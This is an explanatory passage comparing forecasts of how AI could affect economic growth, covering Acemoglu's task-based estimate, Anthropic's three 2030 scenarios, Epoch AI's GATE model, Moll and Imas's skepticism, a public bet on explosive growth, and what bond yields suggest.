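Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between the industries most and least exposed to AI. Such a gap could be an early sign that AI was raising productivity where firms use it most, but it would also suggest that the benefits were still narrow. Faster productivity growth in the least exposed industries, which include construction, utilities and transport, would be a better sign of broad benefits, but their trend had changed little by mid-2026.

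## Forecasts by models, experts and markets

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI might add about 0.1 percentage points a year, while Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, suggests that growth could exceed 20% a year under certain conditions (both cited in Harford, 2025, *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*). Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much of the economy AI will reach. Most of the rest comes from assumptions about how much AI will lower the cost of the work it reaches and how much new capital people can build to take advantage of it.

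### The formula behind the low estimates

Acemoglu multiplied the affected tasks' share of total costs by the average saving on those tasks to get his estimate. The result is the rise in the whole economy's productivity when the improvements are small, under Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of a bakery's costs and AI makes it 25% cheaper, the bakery can produce the same bread for 0.5% less.

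In 2024 Acemoglu used this formula to estimate that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year (recounted in 梁 2026, *谁想体验一把集体失业？*). He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of work and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. He used experiments with office tasks to estimate that AI would cut the tasks' labour costs by 27%, and so their total cost by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

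The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs that year. Their results ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. They drew higher estimates from the published studies of how much work AI could affect, how much of it firms would automate and how much firms would save.

Moderate differences in each input are enough to produce a tenfold gap. If AI could affect 60% of work instead of 20%, firms automated half of that work instead of 23%, and they saved 40% of labour costs on the automated tasks instead of 27%, TFP would rise by 6.4% over ten years, close to Aghion and Bunel's median. Most of the difference here comes from breadth, because the share of all work that AI does rises from 4.6% to 30%, while the saving on each task rises by only half. Acemoglu's weakest input is the share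 that firms will automate. He took it from a study of computer vision, which is a poor guide to how fast firms will adopt language models.

The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to a much bigger improvement. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so if AI doubled productivity in all three, total output would rise by about 20%. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth. This assumes customers would buy twice as many cars, contracts and loans. If they bought no more than before, half the workers and equipment in those industries could move elsewhere, and total output would rise by only about 10%.

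None of these calculations could predict a growth singularity, because they all describe a one-off gain. They also leave out the extra capital people would build once AI made capital more useful.

### Three scenarios from Anthropic

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, start from the same formula but solve the model exactly, so that it can handle larger changes. They also add the response of capital and employment. Their model covers the United States from 2026 to 2030. It divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (62%) and all others, such as builders and electricians, and assumes that AI can do only cognitive work.

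| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain in that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
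| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Return on capital after wear (6.5% without AI) | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

The scenarios are not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. All three start from the estimate that people use AI for about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. To reach the 30% in the extreme scenario, that share would have to multiply by 2.4 every year, while the gain on each task also grew.

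In the extreme scenario, capital contributes more to the rise in output than AI's direct effect on productivity does. Total factor productivity ends up 13.4% higher, and most of the remaining rise comes from a capital stock that is 56% larger. Building that much capital by 2030 would be very hard. The model's capital stock starts at about 3.5 times annual output, so between mid-2026 and 2030 the United States would have to invest roughly three-quarters of its output, compared with about a quarter without AI, or raise a very large amount of money abroad.

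Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by about 3% for every 1% rise in what capital earns before depreciation, without checking whether savers would provide the money. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would produce less, but argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build within a year or two.

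This assumption explains how growth can reach 15% without anything like Hanson's condition. The model has only one kind of capital, so the return on capital is also the return on the marginal project, and it rises by less than two percentage points. Growth is fast because investment surges at almost the old rate of return while AI spreads through office work. The scenario describes a burst of growth, because nothing in it would keep growth at 15% after AI has finished spreading.

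Automating the remaining cognitive work could prolong the burst. Cognitive workers earn about 37% of national income in the model. With the model's elasticity of 0.5, the weak-link formula implies that infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work would multiply output by 1.6 if the displaced workers and equipment stayed idle, or by about 2.5 if they all moved to other work. Not counting any extra capital, that is enough for roughly four to eight years of growth at 15% instead of 2%.

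The limits would show up in wages first. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations falls 11.5% below its ordinary path, while pay in other occupations rises 34% above it because physical labour has become scarce. Korinek and colleagues stop in 2030 largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics, which could relieve this shortage. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version for general readers, also states that the scenarios do not include highly capable robots.

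Research adds very little. A bigger economy spends more on research, but new ideas take decades to build up, and by 2030 the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. The model has no loop in which better technology automates more tasks, so it cannot produce a singularity.

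Anthropic sells AI and published the paper through its own institute, so it has an interest in how people see these figures. However, Korinek and Jones are academic economists who had studied AI and growth for years, and 18 economists, including Acemoglu, Restrepo and Tonetti, commented on a draft. Anthropic did not ask the reviewers to endorse the conclusions, and it lists criticisms it has not yet addressed. Some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as only a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

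News coverage can easily drop the warning that these scenarios are not predictions. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *머스크 등 “경제 성장 해법은 AI뿐”… 커지는 거품론에 맞선 ‘성장 잠재력’*, reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told a meeting in Bangkok in October that US output could reach $44 trillion in 2030 if AI kept improving. That figure comes from the extreme scenario, but the article presents it as the outlook from Anthropic's internal model and doesn't mention the other two scenarios. Clark conceded that the number sounds very strange. A few days earlier, the International Monetary Fund had estimated that US output could be 0.8% below the Fund's main forecast by 2028 if AI disappointed and investment slumped.

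### Why some models go faster

Epoch AI's GATE model links spending on computing power to automation and growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in the model may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of all economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, requires automating about 50–70% of them. Epoch AI was surprised to find such large effects long before full automation.

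In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI also does 30% of human work, but GATE allows AI to do far more in each task. Korinek and colleagues assume that work becomes 2.2 times as productive when AI takes it over. In GATE, investors can keep buying computing power to run more AI workers, so the amount of work done on an automated task can grow many times over.

GATE also assumes weaker bottlenecks. Its substitution parameter of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.61, compared with 0.5 in Anthropic's model and 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. With GATE's elasticity, infinitely productive AI in 30% of tasks would multiply output by about 2.5 under the weak-link formula if all displaced workers and equipment moved to other tasks. That is enough for five years of growth at 20% a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise only 1.7-fold, enough for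 less than three years of growth at that rate.

GATE's most optimistic assumption is that any task can be automated with enough computing power and good enough software. It doesn't model a separate supply of robots, so it can't show how long AI would take to spread from office work to physical work such as maintaining sewers.

Growth does not necessarily keep accelerating once an economy has automated everything. Cunningham (2025), who collects forecasts of AI's economic effects, describes a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines take over all work within 20 years and growth rises to about 18% a year. In a faster version, machines take over within five years and output doubles every four years, which is about 19% a year. In this model, earlier automation therefore affects when the boom starts much more than how fast the economy grows.

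| Forecast | Share of work done by AI | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 5% within ten years | Less than 0.07 points of extra TFP growth a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% in 2030 | 2.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% in 2030 | 5.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% in 2030 | 15.4% |
| Epoch AI, GATE | 30% | May exceed 20% |
| Epoch AI, GATE | About 50–70% | Above 30% |
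| Korinek and Suh | 100% within 20 years | About 18% |

Forecasts of growth under 6% assume that AI will do no more than about an eighth of all work, and those above 15% assume at least 30%. Above that level, forecasts that assume more automation don't consistently predict faster growth. Korinek and Suh assume full automation but get slower growth than GATE, which assumes that AI will do a third of all work, because growth then depends on how much people save and how productive each new machine is.

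### The case against double-digit growth soon

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), who are very optimistic about AI itself, make the most direct argument against the high forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding and that standard growth theory allows output to double every year. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast.

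One way to judge a growth forecast is to consider how rich a country would become instead of how fast it would grow. A country needs growth of only 4.7% a year to become twice as rich in 15 years, though that may sound like a huge change. Growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This comparison is a good check on claims that growth will stay in double digits for decades. It is less useful for judging forecasts of a short burst, since output in Anthropic's extreme scenario is only 40% higher in 2030 than in mid-2026.

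According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth soon would require five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation spreads quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, instead of moving their spending to messy jobs, personal services or goods that need scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
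4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy a lot of economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

The best reply is that a burst of fast growth does not need all five assumptions. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which appeared before their article, argues that partial automation can cause a surge even with serious bottlenecks, as long as it happens within about ten years. Anthropic's extreme scenario is a counterexample. In it, growth passes 15% even though AI does no physical work, which violates the first assumption, and faster research adds almost nothing, which violates the fifth.

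The same scenario shows why the third assumption is so important. The scenario requires an extraordinary amount of investment, but workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Owners could keep demand high for some years by spending that income on more data centres and factories. They would stop if they doubted that anyone would eventually buy what the factories made.

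Moll and Imas are also right that spending moves towards whatever machines can't do, as in Baumol's cost disease, but this shift limits how long a boom can last more than how fast it can begin.

Cyberattacks look like the weakest of the five. If attacks destroyed 5% of output every year, people would be poorer, but growth would fall only in the year the losses began. To hold growth at 10% instead of 15%, the losses would have to rise by about another 5% of output each year.

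In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, an earlier debate about AI and explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that poorer economies have grown at double-digit rates many times while catching up with rich ones. Those countries could copy existing technology and sell to foreign customers who were already rich, and a worldwide boom would have neither advantage. But they also built roads, factories and housing fast enough to keep up with 10% growth, so physical construction does not rule out growth at that rate.

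William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 in total on fast growth, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above its previous peak from a year or more earlier. Anthropic's extreme scenario would narrowly meet that threshold.

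The odds of four to one imply a probability of 20%, which is the dividing line between the two sides and not a forecast by either. Someone who expects a boom should also demand better odds, because she would already be rich when she collected her winnings. If a dollar would be worth only half as much to Albanie or Cohen in a boom, they would need a probability of 33% to break even. The bet also tests less than the article claims, because Moll would win it even if output per person grew by 14% every year, which would prove his argument wrong.

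### Insiders, economists and the public

People who build AI tend to expect much faster growth than economists do. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could push growth to roughly 10–15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as writing that the coming decade could bring 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advises people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100% a year. The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year* reports a much lower guess from Elon Musk, who expects US growth to double from about 2% to 4% in 2027.

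Moll and Imas suspect that insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. A programmer who has seen AI take over most of her work may find it hard to imagine how little has changed at a building site. They also suggest that some people believe what suits them, or are drawn in by the elegant mathematics of growth theory. These may well explain a mistake, but they don't show that insiders have made one. Economists could also be extrapolating too much from the 150 years of 2% growth they know best.

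Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) observes that the two groups remain far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that they differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI. Disagreement of this kind can persist even when both sides see the same evidence. Suppose an economist initially puts the probability of explosive growth at 0.1% and an engineer puts it at 20%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if explosive growth is coming. The economist's probability rises to 1% and the engineer's to 71%, so they end up further apart, although neither has made an error.

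Anthropic also had Morning Consult ask 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. Korinek and colleagues put the typical answers into their model and got a result close to the substantial scenario, with output about 10% higher than without AI. About 10% of respondents held views that matched the extreme scenario.

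Respondents disagreed sharply. About 30% expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suited it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half. They did not forecast growth themselves, so the results depend on Anthropic's model as well as on their answers. The survey is therefore better evidence of what people think AI can do than of how it will affect the economy.

### What interest rates suggest

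Bond prices reflect the forecasts of investors, who lose money if they are wrong. People who expect to be much richer will save only for a higher return, as in Hanson's supply equation, so an expected boom should raise interest rates.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned this into a test of whether markets expect transformative AI. In their basic calculation, the real (after-inflation) interest rate equals expected growth plus one percentage point for impatience. Growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. People who expected AI to kill everyone would also have little reason to save, so low rates are evidence against both outcomes.

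Actual rates were far below the level that explosive growth would imply. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and had averaged 0.7% over the year. No real rate in the data Chow and colleagues examined had ever exceeded 5%. Investors at that time clearly did not regard explosive growth within 30 years as nearly certain.

But the test is much less sensitive to a boom that investors consider merely possible. As Chow and colleagues explain, interest rates under uncertainty reflect the probability of each outcome, weighted by how much an extra dollar would be worth in it. An extra dollar is worth little to people who have become rich in a boom, so the boom gets a low weight.

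Suppose a bond pays $1 in 30 years and investors see a 20% chance that explosive growth will have made that dollar almost worthless to them by then. They will pay about 20% less for the bond than they otherwise would. Spread over 30 years, the discount adds only about three-quarters of a percentage point to the annual interest rate. Even a 50% chance would add no more than about 2.3 points.

The effect of a 20% chance of explosive growth on real interest rates is hard to detect. The basic calculation gives a real rate of 3% for ordinary growth, but the actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. That error of 1.4 points is almost twice the size of the effect. Shorter bonds should react more strongly to a boom that is expected soon. A 20% chance of a boom that doubled incomes before a ten-year bond matured would raise the annual rate on that bond by about one point.

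The test also casts doubt on Anthropic's extreme scenario. If Americans expected growth of 15% to last, the real interest rate would be about 16% by Chow and colleagues' calculation, but the return on capital in the scenario is only 8.3%. It can be that low because Korinek and colleagues do not model decisions to save. If savers demanded a return close to 16%, many of the data centres in the scenario would not be worth building, and growth would be slower.

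Changes in interest rates after AI news are somewhat easier to interpret than the level of rates. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, including yields on inflation-protected bonds. In a standard model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or to see extreme outcomes, such as extraordinary wealth or human extinction, as less likely.

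A fall in yields after AI model releases is the opposite of what we would expect if each release had persuaded investors that a boom was coming. But markets react only to surprises, so a release could lower yields even while AI was improving quickly, if investors had expected an even better model. The sample also includes few releases, and other economic news in the following weeks could have moved yields.

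By September 2026 bond yields were rising. A significant part of the increase appeared to be in real rates, according to a report by the brokerage Dolat Capital described in The Tribune. Chow and colleagues would predict a rise in real rates if investors had begun to expect faster growth. The brokerage, however, pointed to heavy government borrowing, the end of very loose monetary policy in Japan, and higher spending on infrastructure and defence. The US government also had $8 trillion of debt to refinance, and central banks had become more willing to raise rates.

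AI investment can also push up interest rates, even if it never produces a boom. Companies that once returned cash to shareholders now borrow to build data centres, competing for savings with governments and other borrowers. This demand alone may lead lenders to charge a higher rate, even if they expect the data centres to lose money.
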